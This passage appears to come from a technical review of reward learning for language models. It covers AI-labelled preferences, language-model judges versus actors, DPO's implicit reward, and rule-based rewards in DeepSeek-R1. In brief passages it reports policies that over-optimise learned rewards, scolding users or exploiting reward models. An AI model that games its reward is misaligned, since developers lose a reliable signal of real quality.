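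In the reinforcement learning stage, the starting policy generated two responses to each harmful prompt. The researchers gave both responses and a principle to another language model, in a multiple-choice question about which response was better, and used the probability of each answer as the label. Under one principle, the better response was the one "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give. The researchers mixed 182,831 of these labels with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, trained a separate reward model on the mixture and ran reinforcement learning as usual. People no longer labelled harm, but they still judged helpfulness and wrote the principles.

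A label that is a probability teaches a reward model something different from a plain choice. If the label is $p$ and the gap between the two scores is $\Delta$, the loss is

$$-p \ln \sigma(\Delta) - (1-p)\ln \sigma(-\Delta)$$

which is lowest where $\sigma(\Delta) = p$. A 60% label asks for a gap of $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41 points, whereas a 100% label asks for the widest gap possible. When the labelling model reasoned in writing first, it usually committed to one answer, so its labels came out close to 0 or 100%. Policies trained on those labels gave more extreme responses. Bai and colleagues got the best results by limiting the labels to between 40% and 60%, which holds every target gap to 0.41 points.

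In conversations with crowdworkers, the resulting policies were less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than policies trained on human labels for harm. The comparison somewhat favoured the policies trained on model-written labels, because evaluators were told to prefer engagement over evasion and the human labels had been collected before that instruction was introduced. Model-written labels did not prevent overoptimisation either. With too much training, policies scolded users or told them "you are valid, valued, and cared for" in reply to most hostile prompts.

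*Constitutional AI* changed too many things at once to show how a model's labels compare with human ones. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) at Google made that comparison in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, where RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback. The policies and reward models all started from the smallest version of Google's PaLM 2, and differed mainly in whether people or the large version of PaLM 2 had labelled the preference pairs. The researchers gave the labelling model every pair in both orders and averaged the two results, because the order affected its choice. People then compared the trained policies with one another and with the starting policy.

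| Comparison | Summaries: share won | Helpful dialogue: share won |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels against starting policy | 73% | 64% |
| AI labels against starting policy | 71% | 63% |
| AI labels against human labels | 50% | 52% |
| Direct AI scores against starting policy | 74% | 66% |

On prompts that tested harmlessness, evaluators rated 88% of responses harmless from the policy trained with AI labels, 76% from the policy trained with human labels and 64% from the starting policy. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labelling cost less than a tenth as much as human labelling.

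The large PaLM 2 agreed with human choices between summaries 78% of the time, slightly above the 73–77% agreement among people. But the 78% covers only pairs where the human labeller was highly confident, so the two figures are not quite comparable. The smallest PaLM 2 agreed with people only 62.7% of the time, yet a policy trained on its labels beat the starting policy 68% of the time. A reward model can average out many random errors, but not a preference that the labelling model applies consistently, such as one for long answers.

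Lee and colleagues also tried leaving out the reward model. In direct RLAIF, the language model rates each response from 1 to 10 during policy training, and the score is the average rating, weighted by probability:

$$s(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i \, P(i \mid y, x)$$

A judge that gives 20% probability to a 6, 50% to a 7 and 30% to an 8 returns the weighted average, 7.1, which the researchers rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. With the same small judge, people preferred summaries from a policy trained with direct scoring to those from one trained with a reward model 60% of the time. The reward model may have lost information in learning from the judge, or it may have become less accurate as the policy changed; the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations. Direct scoring needs a judgement for every response in training, whereas a labeller for a reward model labels the data only once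 and so can be much larger. In the dialogue test, the judge and the starting policy were the same model, an early case of self-judging.

### The same kind of model in each role

A language model that can recognise good behaviour might also be able to act well. In *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* (2025, first released in 2024), Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues compared language models as judges and as actors in games, web pages and robot control.

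In the acting arm, OpenAI's GPT-4o chose each action directly, with its weights fixed. Its prompt contained the task, the history so far, examples from expert play, and instructions to reason step by step, criticise its choice and revise it.

In the scoring part of the study, a smaller open model (Llama 3 for text, PaliGemma for images) compared pairs of observations from recorded play and picked the one that showed more progress, or neither. The researchers fitted a reward function to these choices with the Bradley–Terry formula, then trained a standard reinforcement learning agent on that function instead of the environment's own reward.

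| Domain | What the agent does | Acting compared with scoring | Next observation predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniWob-Hard | Completes five hard web-page tasks | About equal | 65% |
| Wordle | Guesses a hidden word from coloured clues | Worse | 28% |
| NetHack | Explores a randomly generated dungeon | Worse | 0% |
| MetaWorld | Moves a robot arm, using camera images | Worse | Not applicable |

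Each result is an average over ten random seeds. Klissarov and colleagues published the domain scores only as a bar chart, but they report that the scoring arm averaged 89.9 out of 100, compared with 86.3 for agents trained on human-designed rewards. The 89.9 reflects extra fine-tuning of PaliGemma for MetaWorld. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini Pro acted about as well as GPT-4o, so the weakness was not specific to one model.

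The study's NetHack result concerns earning points more than playing well, because the study measured the in-game score and prompted the judge to favour it. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026), which trains language models to play NetHack, also reports a separate measure of progress because the score does not always track progress towards winning.

### Rewards written as code

The study used a language model as a source of reward in four ways, and only having it compare observations worked in every domain. Asking the model for a number from 0 to 5 did nearly as well on MiniWob-Hard but much worse on NetHack. The worst method overall measured how closely the internal representation of an observation matched that of a written goal.

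In the remaining method, the model writes a program that computes a reward from features of the situation, such as the position of a robot's gripper. Developers can read the program, and running it takes almost no compute, but the model must select the right quantities and combine them correctly. On MetaWorld, agents trained on GPT-4o's programs succeeded 76% of the time when the programs could use the robot's internal readings and the prompt gave background knowledge about the task. Without that knowledge, success fell to 5%. When the programs used camera images instead, expert demonstrations raised success from 0% to 79%. Agents trained on image comparisons by PaliGemma, a much smaller model, succeeded 72% of the time without background knowledge or demonstrations.

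### Why scoring worked better

Klissarov and colleagues suggest that the language models did not know the action space well, or what each action would do. To test this, they gave a model the current observation and an action and asked which of two observations came next. They also gave it two successive observations and asked which of two actions had led from the first to the second. One option was correct and the other random, so guessing would be right half the time. The model did relatively poorly on both tests. The table's last column comes from a harder version of the first test, in which the model had to write the next observation instead of choosing it.

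A judge does not need this knowledge. It can recognise that an open door is progress without knowing which key press opens it, and the agent learns the key presses by trial and error. This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Klissarov and colleagues say that other factors must be at work in Wordle, and giving GPT-4o the learned reward in its prompt did not significantly improve its play. Knowing which situations are good was evidently not enough. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2026) studies a related problem, the knowing-doing gap, in which a model fails to act on knowledge it has.

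The learned rewards also made credit assignment easier. In a small grid world, an agent had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The environment gave a reward of 1 at the goal and nothing before it. The learned reward rose when the agent picked up the key and again when it opened the door, so the agent could learn from each action soon after taking it. It reached a high success rate in a fraction of the steps that an agent with the environment's reward needed. In Wordle, the learned reward correlated almost perfectly with a near-optimal player's value function, which is the total future reward expected from each position.

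However, when the researchers changed the meaning of Wordle's colours, the judge's preferences correlated poorly with good play until the prompt included the new rules. When they used the prompt to encourage exploration in NetHack, performance collapsed if they collected preferences only once, before training. The agent needed fresh comparisons as it changed, much as the summarisation policies of 2019 had.

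### Fine-tuning for each role

An agent trained with PaliGemma's rewards succeeded only 15% of the time on one MetaWorld task, pushing an object into a hole. To make PaliGemma a better judge, Klissarov and colleagues trained it to describe images of the task, using captions written by GPT-4o. About 100 captions were enough to greatly increase the agent's success, and PaliGemma's results on general image-understanding tests fell only slightly. They separately trained PaliGemma to act by imitating expert demonstrations, replacing some of its rarest tokens with codes for robot movements. It eventually acted well, but lost most of its general abilities.

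The difference in forgetting may come as much from the training as from the role. Caption writing is close to what PaliGemma already did, and the longest run made 10 passes over the data. Imitation used an unfamiliar output format and ran for up to 6,000 passes. A fairer test would compare the two after equal amounts of training, or train the actor to respond in words it had already been trained on.

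### How fair the comparison was

The main comparison is also uneven. The scoring arm includes an agent that trained in the environment, for hundreds of millions of steps in NetHack, while GPT-4o got instructions and examples but no training in the environment. GPT-4o was the stronger language model, but that hardly makes up for the missing training. The result shows that in 2024 a language model plus a trained agent beat a language model alone. It is weak evidence of a generation-verification gap, the difference in difficulty between producing a good response and recognising one.

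An appendix to the final version makes the comparison somewhat fairer by fine-tuning the acting model too. After a million samples, reinforcement learning alone had brought the acting model to 9% success, while the scoring approach reached 72%. Imitating experts did better than both, bringing the acting model to 87%. An acting model that had first learned from experts fell from 92% to 65% during reinforcement learning, which suggests a badly tuned run more than a limit of using language models to act.

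The scoring approach used about 1/350 as much computation as imitation. Much of that reduction probably comes from training a small agent instead of a large language model. It would not apply to ordinary RLHF, where the policy is a large language model.

### Stronger actors since 2025

In 2025, *How well can LLMs provide planning feedback in grounded environments?* still described language models as weak when they act directly but useful as a source of feedback. They have since become much better at acting directly.

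In *When are LLMs Sufficient Policy Optimizers for Sequential RL Tasks?*, Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill (2026) let a language model learn from practice, which GPT-4o had lacked, without changing its weights. Gemini 3 Pro reads code describing the observations, actions and reward, then writes policies as Python programs. The programs run in the environment, and the model studies the best one's results and writes improved versions. With ten candidate programs per round, this approach matched or beat the best standard reinforcement learning method in 15 of 19 environments, usually with far less practice. The ties include two grid worlds that neither approach solved.

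On each of four Meta-World tasks, the method needed less practice than standard reinforcement learning. It fell short on the MuJoCo tasks, where a policy must set the force at each joint. Meta-World's actions are movements of the robot's hand, which are easier to reason about in words, so the results fit the earlier explanation that knowledge of the action space matters. But the standard agents started untrained, while Gemini had already been pretrained, so here the unequal effort favours the language model.

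The largest change was in NetHack. According to Kenny (2026), in *An LLM Beat NetHack*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won the game on 21 September 2026, on its third attempt, after 37,140 turns. Models Kenny tried in January had struggled. Astra wrote its own harness, the software that connects a model to the game, which let it send actions in batches, automate tedious steps and keep notes in files. It could also consult NetHack's source code. GPT-4o had none of this, so the win reflects a better harness as well as a better model. In *PRO-LONG* (2026), changing only the harness, by adding a simple memory to a coding agent, significantly improved the agent's NetHack play.

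In *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Chen (2026) reports that frontier models went within months from barely winning the card game to winning over 90% of games at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest.

None of these projects puts one current model in both roles with equal training, so they don't settle whether judging is still easier than acting. They do show that the poor acting of 2024 was not a fixed limit of language models. Using a language model as a judge still has a practical advantage where speed matters. A robot may need 50 commands a second, which is hard for a large language model to supply, but a small network trained on that model's judgements can run much faster.

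## 2023–2025: reading a reward out of the policy itself

Every score in the systems described so far came from a trained reward model, a judge's answer to a question, or a program. In 2023, *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO), a paper from a group at Stanford University, showed that a policy's own probabilities can also supply a score. The method trains a policy directly on preference pairs, with no separate reward model and no sampling during training.

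### From the objective to the loss

The derivation starts from the ordinary RLHF objective, the average score minus the KL penalty. For a single prompt $x$, that is

$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\left[r(x,y) - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

Since $r = \beta \ln e^{r/\beta}$, the reward can move inside the logarithm. The objective then becomes

$$\beta \ln Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\big), \qquad \pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

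where $Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The first term does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions match, so the best possible policy is $\pi^*$. It multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales.

Nobody can compute $\pi^*$ directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every response the model could write. DPO uses the equation in the other direction. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

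$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \ln Z(x)$$

The troublesome $Z(x)$ is still there, but it is the same for every response to a prompt. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores for one prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. Putting the trainable policy $\pi$ in place of the unknown $\pi^*$ leaves the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\ln \sigma\left(\beta \ln \frac{\pi(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x)} - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)}\right)$$

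This is the reward model's loss with $\beta \ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ written where $r$ used to be.

A prompt with only three possible responses shows the round trip, with $\beta = 1$:

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Best policy's probability | $\beta \ln(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 1 | 0.784 | 0.45 |
| B | 0.30 | 0 | 0.173 | −0.55 |
| C | 0.20 | −1 | 0.042 | −1.55 |

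The values in the last column are all 0.55 below the true rewards, which is $\ln Z$. The gaps between them are exactly right.

### What the implicit reward means

The quantity $\beta \ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is the implicit reward, and a policy used to score responses this way is an implicit reward model. The score measures how much more likely a response is under the policy than under the reference model, not how likely it is in absolute terms. With $\beta = 0.1$, a response that the policy makes ten times as likely scores 0.23, whether its probability rose from 1% to 10% or from one in a trillion to ten in a trillion. Before training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so every response scores 0.

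Each DPO update raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The weight on each update is the sigmoid $\sigma$ of the rejected response's implicit reward minus the chosen one's. It starts at 1/2, approaches 1 for pairs that the implicit reward ranks badly wrong, and approaches 0 for pairs that it ranks correctly by a wide margin. In experiments without this weight, the model could degenerate.

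A separate reward model now looked unnecessary, partly because of a theorem. Reward functions that differ only by a constant for each prompt predict the same human choices and lead to the same best policy. Under mild assumptions, every family of such functions has a member of the form $\beta \ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, so writing the reward this way loses no generality. DPO is also much simpler to run than PPO, which needs a reward model, a value model and constant sampling.

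DPO also did well in its first tests. On Reddit summaries, with GPT-4 as the judge, DPO beat the reference summaries about 61% of the time and PPO about 57%, each at its best sampling setting. People comparing the two directly preferred DPO's summaries 58% of the time. On news articles, which neither policy had trained on, DPO beat the reference summaries 36% of the time and PPO 26%. The dialogue experiment was a weaker test because the researchers could not get a publicly available PPO model to beat a pretrained model with no further training. They instead compared DPO with best-of-128 sampling, a rough substitute for PPO, and DPO did about as well. None of the models had more than 6 billion parameters.

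### A detour that should not help

By 2025, most of the strongest models still came from the longer method of training a reward model and then running reinforcement learning against it. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) explains why this is odd.

Suppose the reward model and the policy can represent exactly the same reward functions. Reward model training picks the function that makes the human labels most probable. DPO chooses from the same functions by the same criterion but represents each one as a policy, so it selects the same one. If reinforcement learning then finds the exact best policy for that reward, the result is the policy DPO finds directly. Swamy and colleagues prove this with and without a reference model, assuming perfect optimisation and a network that can represent the policies in question.

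In terms of information theory, training a policy through a separate reward model looks worse than useless. Processing data can lose information about its source but cannot add any (the data processing inequality), and a reward model is a processed version of the human labels. New responses from the policy add no human judgement either, because the reward model labels them.

So they ran the comparison, on Reddit summaries with the Pythia family of open models. Both routes started from the same supervised model, used the same human preference pairs and trained the policy with the same DPO loss and settings. In the two-stage route, they first trained a scalar reward model on the pairs. A policy then wrote 25 summaries for each prompt, the reward model ranked them, and the top and bottom summaries became a new pair for DPO. A revised version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, submitted to the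 ICLR 2026 conference, gives the share of summaries that GPT-4o preferred to human-written ones, averaged over three runs:

| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| DPO on the human pairs | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| DPO, two passes over the pairs | 52.2% | Not reported |
| Two-stage, sampling from the supervised policy | 56.1% | 60.8% |
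| Two-stage, sampling from the DPO policy | 59.3% | 59.4% |

The indirect route did better at both sizes, and it even improved policies that DPO had already trained on the same labels. The routes still differed in their training pairs, though. The best and worst of 25 summaries probably differ more clearly than the two summaries in a typical human-labelled pair, and clearer pairs may be easier to learn from.

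### Five explanations that fell short

Perhaps a policy learns more from responses it wrote itself. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) reached this view in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* by ruling out other explanations. In their most telling test, they saved every pair of responses that a policy generated and a preference model labelled throughout a training run, then shuffled the pairs and trained a fresh policy on them. Only the order had changed, but on three of four datasets the new policy fell well short of the original. Swamy and colleagues reply that nobody has given a mechanism for this, since the sampled responses add no information. Given a reward model, one could in principle calculate the best policy without sampling. That is true, but nobody can do the calculation for a real language model, and the reply does not explain the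 shuffling result.

DPO's weak regularisation towards the reference model may explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it. The DPO loss covers only responses in the dataset, so the policy can drift on all others. Swamy and colleagues accept that this contributes. However, other researchers had added a proper KL penalty to DPO without closing the gap, some methods with no reference model do well, and both methods in the Pythia runs used the same regularisation.

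Another possible explanation is computational. Extra samples might make optimisation easier, just as filling in a few more squares makes a Sudoku easier even if it already had only one solution. To test this, the researchers nearly tripled the number of prompts for which the policy generated samples and the reward model labelled them, but the win rate barely changed.

Another possibility is that reward models make better use than policies of varied data, such as the human pairs, which came from many different models. Swamy and colleagues built a narrower dataset, using only samples from the supervised policy, with labels from GPT-4o. A two-stage round on top of DPO still brought an improvement, which counts against this idea. But when training started from the supervised policy, the two-stage route only roughly matched DPO. They call this unsurprising, because both were training on samples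 from the same policy with different labels. Still, much of the first-round advantage disappeared once the offline data came from the starting policy, as one would expect if the source of the samples mattered.

The fifth explanation, that scalar reward models generalise better to unfamiliar responses, turned out to be true but incomplete. The researchers compared a scalar model, a policy that scores by its log-probability alone, and a DPO policy with its implicit reward. On held-out human pairs, the scalar model did best and the DPO policy worst. The order was the same when each scorer picked the best of many new summaries. The explanation does not account for why models with the same starting point, data and loss differ even on familiar kinds of text.

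### Judging as the simpler thing to learn

Their own answer is a generation-verification gap. They illustrate it with a maze, where judging a route requires learning only to check whether it reaches the exit without going through a wall, while walking the maze requires learning which way to turn at every junction.

A policy faces the walker's problem because it chooses token by token. Setting the KL penalty aside and writing $s$ for the text so far and $a$ for the next token, the best policy chooses tokens in proportion to $e^{Q(s,a)}$, where

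$$Q(s,a) = \ln \sum_{y \text{ beginning with } s,\,a} e^{r(y)}$$

The sum runs over every response that could still follow. Computing a reward from such a policy takes only logarithms, while finding the policy for a given reward takes reinforcement learning. Even if policies and reward functions match one to one, one can be far harder to learn from examples than the other.

The rest of the argument depends on the assumption that neural networks learn simple functions from fewer examples than complicated ones, even when the network is large enough for both. If so, the first stage finds a fairly simple reward function. Reinforcement learning then searches only the policies that are best for some simple reward, whereas DPO must search all policies with the same limited data. Swamy and colleagues prove that the two-stage route is equivalent to fitting the human labels over this smaller set of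 policies, provided that reinforcement learning works perfectly. They know of no other practical way to restrict the search this way.

Some evidence suggests that judging summaries is simpler than writing them. When a 6.9-billion-parameter policy wrote the candidates, a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model picked winners almost as well as one with 6.9 billion. A reward model much larger than the policy was no better than one of equal size, whereas larger policies wrote clearly better summaries. However, a small reward model could also do well because no one's labels support finer distinctions.

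### Trying to remove the gap

If this explanation is right, the detour through a reward model should bring no advantage when judging a text is as hard as writing it. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways.

The first experiment made writing easier by asking for two-word summaries. When a response is a single token, the best policy and the reward contain the same information, and two words come close to that case. GPT-4o wrote the example pairs, labelled them and judged the results. DPO won 21.9% of comparisons against the reference summaries. Adding a two-stage round raised this to 23.2%, a much smaller gain than on full summaries.

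The next experiment made judging harder by using ROUGE-L, which measures how many words of a summary appear, in the same order, in a human-written reference summary. The models could not see the reference, so a perfect judge would need to have memorised it for every prompt, and a model that knew the reference could write it out. DPO scored 0.354, the two-stage round 0.352 and a second pass of DPO 0.358.

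Both results came out as predicted, but they also fit other explanations. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries than long ones, so a fixed dataset covers more of what the policy might write and fresh samples add less. With ROUGE-L, a reward model without access to the reference has little information for predicting the score, and training on inaccurate scores should not help under any theory.

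They also tested smaller human datasets, and the two-stage route stayed 10 to 12 points ahead throughout, compared with about six points in the revised version's main runs. In their theory, the advantage should vanish with unlimited data, because enough examples would pin down the policy directly. It did not shrink over the range they tried, and they take this to mean that even the full dataset is far too small. That may be right, but a fixed benefit from fresh samples would also produce a constant gap.

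Judging may well be simpler than writing, but that alone doesn't easily explain Tang and colleagues' shuffling test. A learned model had labeled the shuffled pairs, so the new policy had the benefit of whatever simplicity that model brought to the labels, but it still did worse. The timing of the samples seems to matter as well.

### Verifying without being able to write

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that an implicit reward model can learn to rank responses well without learning to write good ones. This counts against the explanation that these models rank poorly because they have to learn to write.

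They consider tasks in which every answer is right or wrong. A verifier with margin $\delta$ gives every right answer a reward at least $\delta$ above every wrong one. They prove that an implicit reward model can do this even if its total probability of right answers is no more than $e^{\delta/\beta}$ times the reference model's. If that factor is modest and the reference model almost never writes a right answer, the trained model can verify answers correctly and still almost never write a right one.

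Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and the reference model gives a correct answer a probability of $e^{-50}$. Training raises this to $e^{-45}$, making the answer about 148 times as likely and adding $0.1 \times 5 = 0.5$ to its reward. If the wrong answers keep roughly their old probabilities, their rewards stay near 0 and the correct answer has the higher reward in every comparison. But its probability is still only about 3 in 100 billion billion, so a computer sampling a billion answers a second would take about 1,100 years on average to produce it. Even a reward margin of 3, at which the loss on a pair is only 0.05, would raise the probability to no more than $e^{-20}$, or one in 485 million.

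This shows only that such a model can exist, so Razin and colleagues tested whether training would produce one. They used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network of points that visit each point once and return to the start. A proposed cycle is easy to check, but finding one is thought to be very hard in general. Each prompt described a network with at least one such cycle. The chosen response listed the points in an order that formed a cycle, and the rejected response in an order that did not. Trained from a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, the implicit reward model ranked 99.3% of test pairs correctly and the scalar model 98.0%. The implicit model's policy never wrote a correct cycle, even for networks it had trained on.

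### Reliance on particular tokens

Implicit reward models still rank ordinary text worse than scalar ones, so Razin and colleagues looked for another cause. They worked out how a single training step on one preference pair changes the reward of some other response. To keep the mathematics manageable, they held the network's internal representations $h$ fixed and trained only the final layer. For a scalar model, the change is

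$$\Delta r(\bar{x}, \bar{y}) = \eta\, g \,\big\langle h_{\bar{x},\bar{y}},\; h_{x,y_{\text{chosen}}} - h_{x,y_{\text{rejected}}} \big\rangle$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g$ is a positive number that is larger when the model ranks the pair badly. The brackets measure how well two representations line up. The new response gains if its representation is more like the chosen response's than the rejected one's, whatever words it uses. Since these representations largely capture meaning, a paraphrase of a good answer gains too.

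For an implicit model, the change in reward also depends on which tokens the responses share. The probabilities of all tokens at a position sum to one, so if training makes "Yes" more likely as the opening of an answer, other openings become less likely. "Certainly" may lose the most because it was a likely alternative. A response that means the same as the chosen one can therefore lose reward. In a simplified setting with one-token responses and fixed representations, an implicit model provably ranks responses made of unseen tokens no better than chance, while a scalar model can still rank them correctly.

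A small experiment demonstrated the problem with prompts that asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The researchers wrote four responses that agreed and four that disagreed, and always labeled the agreeing ones as preferred. Both kinds of reward model learned to rank these responses perfectly. On paraphrases of the same responses, the scalar models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit models ranked only about 2% correctly. Guessing would give 50%, so training had pushed the paraphrases in the wrong direction.

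They then ran a larger comparison with six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. Some reward models trained on UltraFeedback, a set of general chat responses, and others on RewardMATH, a set of maths solutions. These are the shares of test pairs ranked correctly:

| Training data | Test data | Scalar | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Same source | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | Paraphrased or translated responses | 66.5% | 60.2% |
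| Chat | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Maths | Same source | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Maths | A different set of maths solutions | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Maths | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The third row is an exception, because implicit models trained on chat did about ten points better than scalar ones on maths and code. Token reliance explains why scalar models would lose their advantage when the subject changes, but not why they would fall so far behind, which Razin and colleagues leave as an open question. When trained on maths and tested on chat and code, both kinds performed close to chance.

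They also ruled out two simpler causes. Scalar models read only the representation at the end of a response, while implicit ones use every position. Training scalar models on all positions did not eliminate the difference in results, and removing the reference model from the implicit reward did not eliminate it either.

### What the two papers disagree about

Both papers find that a scalar reward model usually ranks unseen text better than an implicit one with the same training, but they give conflicting explanations. Swamy and colleagues say that the implicit model has to learn something as complicated as a generator. Razin and colleagues show that it can learn to rank without learning to generate, and attribute its weakness to reliance on token-level cues.

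Razin and colleagues have the better evidence on this narrow point, and some of it comes from Swamy and colleagues' own tests. Without a reference model, a policy's score is its log-probability. To rank every correct answer above every wrong one, the policy must make some correct answer its likeliest response, so it has to learn to generate, which a policy scored against a reference model does not. If learning to generate were the obstacle, the version without a reference should rank worse, but in Swamy and colleagues' tests it ranked better than DPO. The Hamiltonian cycle evidence is less decisive than it looks. A cycle can be checked one connection at a time, which suits a score summed over tokens, but the quality of a summary may not divide up that way.

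Razin and colleagues agree that a generation-verification gap may well explain why two-stage training produces policies that generate better responses, and they suggest token reliance as a further cause. Their cycle model ranks responses almost perfectly but generates no correct ones, which shows that a policy can fit its preference data without learning the task. Two-stage training would not have helped this model, because reinforcement learning needs an occasional correct sample to reinforce, and the model produced none.

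The two-stage advantage in the Pythia runs also cannot come from the wider spread of a scalar model's scores, which can help reinforcement learning, because DPO was trained only on which summary ranked first and which ranked last, not on the scores.

### Ranking well and writing well

Other experiments confirm that a policy can be good at writing responses but poor at judging them. Tang and colleagues compared policies trained on a fixed set of pairs with policies trained on their own fresh samples. Both used identity preference optimisation, a relative of DPO with a squared loss. An 11-billion-parameter model supplied the "true" preferences, and the policies had 770 million parameters. At the same KL divergence, the policies trained on their own samples generally wrote better responses. But they picked the preferred response in the fixed pairs less than half the time, compared with 60–70%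 for the policies trained on those pairs.

A policy that keeps sampling always trains on the differences between its latest responses. As it improves, it stops writing responses like those in the old pairs, and training doesn't require it to rank them. By contrast, a policy trained on fixed pairs can widen the gap between chosen and rejected responses while making both less likely. In these runs, the log-probability of the chosen responses fell, most clearly for the policies trained on fixed pairs. The lost probability goes to responses outside the dataset, which nobody has compared.

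Better data alone did not solve this. When Tang and colleagues built a fixed dataset from their best policies' responses, labelled by the 11-billion-parameter model, a policy trained on it barely improved on its supervised starting point. Data close to what the starting policy would write did help. Larger policies did not close the gap either. Separate preference models of the same size were more accurate than any of the policies, at 70–90% on their training pairs. But they had the advantage of receiving both responses together, so the comparison was not a fair test of scalar against implicit scores.

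In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) used a stricter test, checking whether a trained policy gives the preferred response a higher probability outright than the rejected one. Most of the public models they tested did so for fewer than 60% of pairs. Llama 2 7B Chat did so for 40% of pairs on one dataset, or 53% after an adjustment for length, since longer responses have lower probabilities. Perfect training on the same objective would have given well over 90% for most choices of $\beta$.

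This measure differs from the accuracy of the implicit reward, and confusing the two makes DPO look either better or worse than it is. In the earlier example, the correct answer's probability rose to $e^{-45}$. If a wrong answer has a probability of $e^{-20}$, the implicit reward ranks the pair correctly, but the raw probabilities, which determine what the policy generates, favor the wrong answer by a factor of 72 billion.

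Chen and colleagues calculated that if the reference model makes the rejected response $e^c$ times as likely as the chosen one, DPO must reduce the loss on that pair to $-\ln \sigma(\beta c)$ to reverse the ranking. Every pair starts with a loss of 0.693. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss must fall to 0.31 when $c = 10$ and to 0.007 when $c = 50$. The loss can therefore fall steadily during training while most wrong rankings remain. In a run with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the wrongly ranked pairs when the validation loss was lowest.

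Early in training, outright ranking accuracy and the win rate of the policy's writing rose together. Once the policy's weights had moved further from the reference model's, ranking accuracy kept rising and the loss on test pairs kept falling, but the win rate fell. Anyone who used ranking accuracy to decide when to stop would have trained for too long.

### Keeping the policy loss in a reward model

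The results so far suggest keeping the two roles apart, but the policy's loss can also be useful for training a judge. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *HAF-RM*, gave one network both a scalar layer and the usual layer that predicts tokens. The training loss was the reward model's loss plus a multiple of the DPO loss, on the same preference pairs. The scalar layer then supplied the scores. Across five datasets, with separate training on each, the average share of test pairs ranked correctly was:

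| Starting model | Standard scalar | Implicit (DPO) | Scalar with added DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 69.5% | 68.6% | 74.1% |
| Mistral 7B, base | 67.1% | 69.8% | 71.8% |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 73.2% | 75.9% | 76.5% |

DPO's lead over the standard method on the Mistral models comes almost entirely from one safety dataset. Without it, the two methods are about level on Mistral, and the standard method is ahead on Phi-2. Implicit scores also transferred badly: after training on one set of chat comparisons, a Phi-2 policy's implicit reward ranked 19% of pairs correctly in the chat portion of RewardBench, a public test of reward models, compared with 84% for the standard model and 85% for the combined one. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the policy's preference for its own style, which fits with the reliance on tokens.

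They attribute the gain to token prediction, which they say keeps the shared network's representations from degrading while the scalar layer learns. The combined loss uses no extra labels. As in the Pythia runs, how much the models learned from the same information depended on how training presented it.

The 2019 attempt to share one network failed because policy training used far more data than there were labels. Liu and colleagues avoided that imbalance by training the policy and scalar layers on the same fixed pairs, with no reinforcement learning. However, the scalar layer tended to score responses from the network's own policy layer higher than responses of similar quality from a separate DPO policy.

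## 2024–2026: reward models that reason and are trained by reinforcement learning

Scalar and implicit reward models both learn from preference pairs, and a policy can exploit the errors of either. DeepSeek avoided this problem in most of the training of its reasoning model R1 by using no learned reward. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) begins with R1-Zero, a version that learned to reason through reinforcement learning without prior supervised fine-tuning. Its reward had two equally weighted parts, accuracy and format. To score accuracy, a program compared the final answer to a maths problem with the known answer, or ran the model's code against tests. The format reward required the model to put its reasoning between specified markers, but neither part scored the reasoning itself.

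R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a US maths competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. Its responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although no part of the reward depended on length.

Guo and colleagues say they kept neural reward models out of reasoning tasks because they had seen policies exploit such models in large-scale reinforcement learning. Retraining the reward models is the standard remedy for this exploitation, but they add that it would take a lot of computation and complicate the pipeline.

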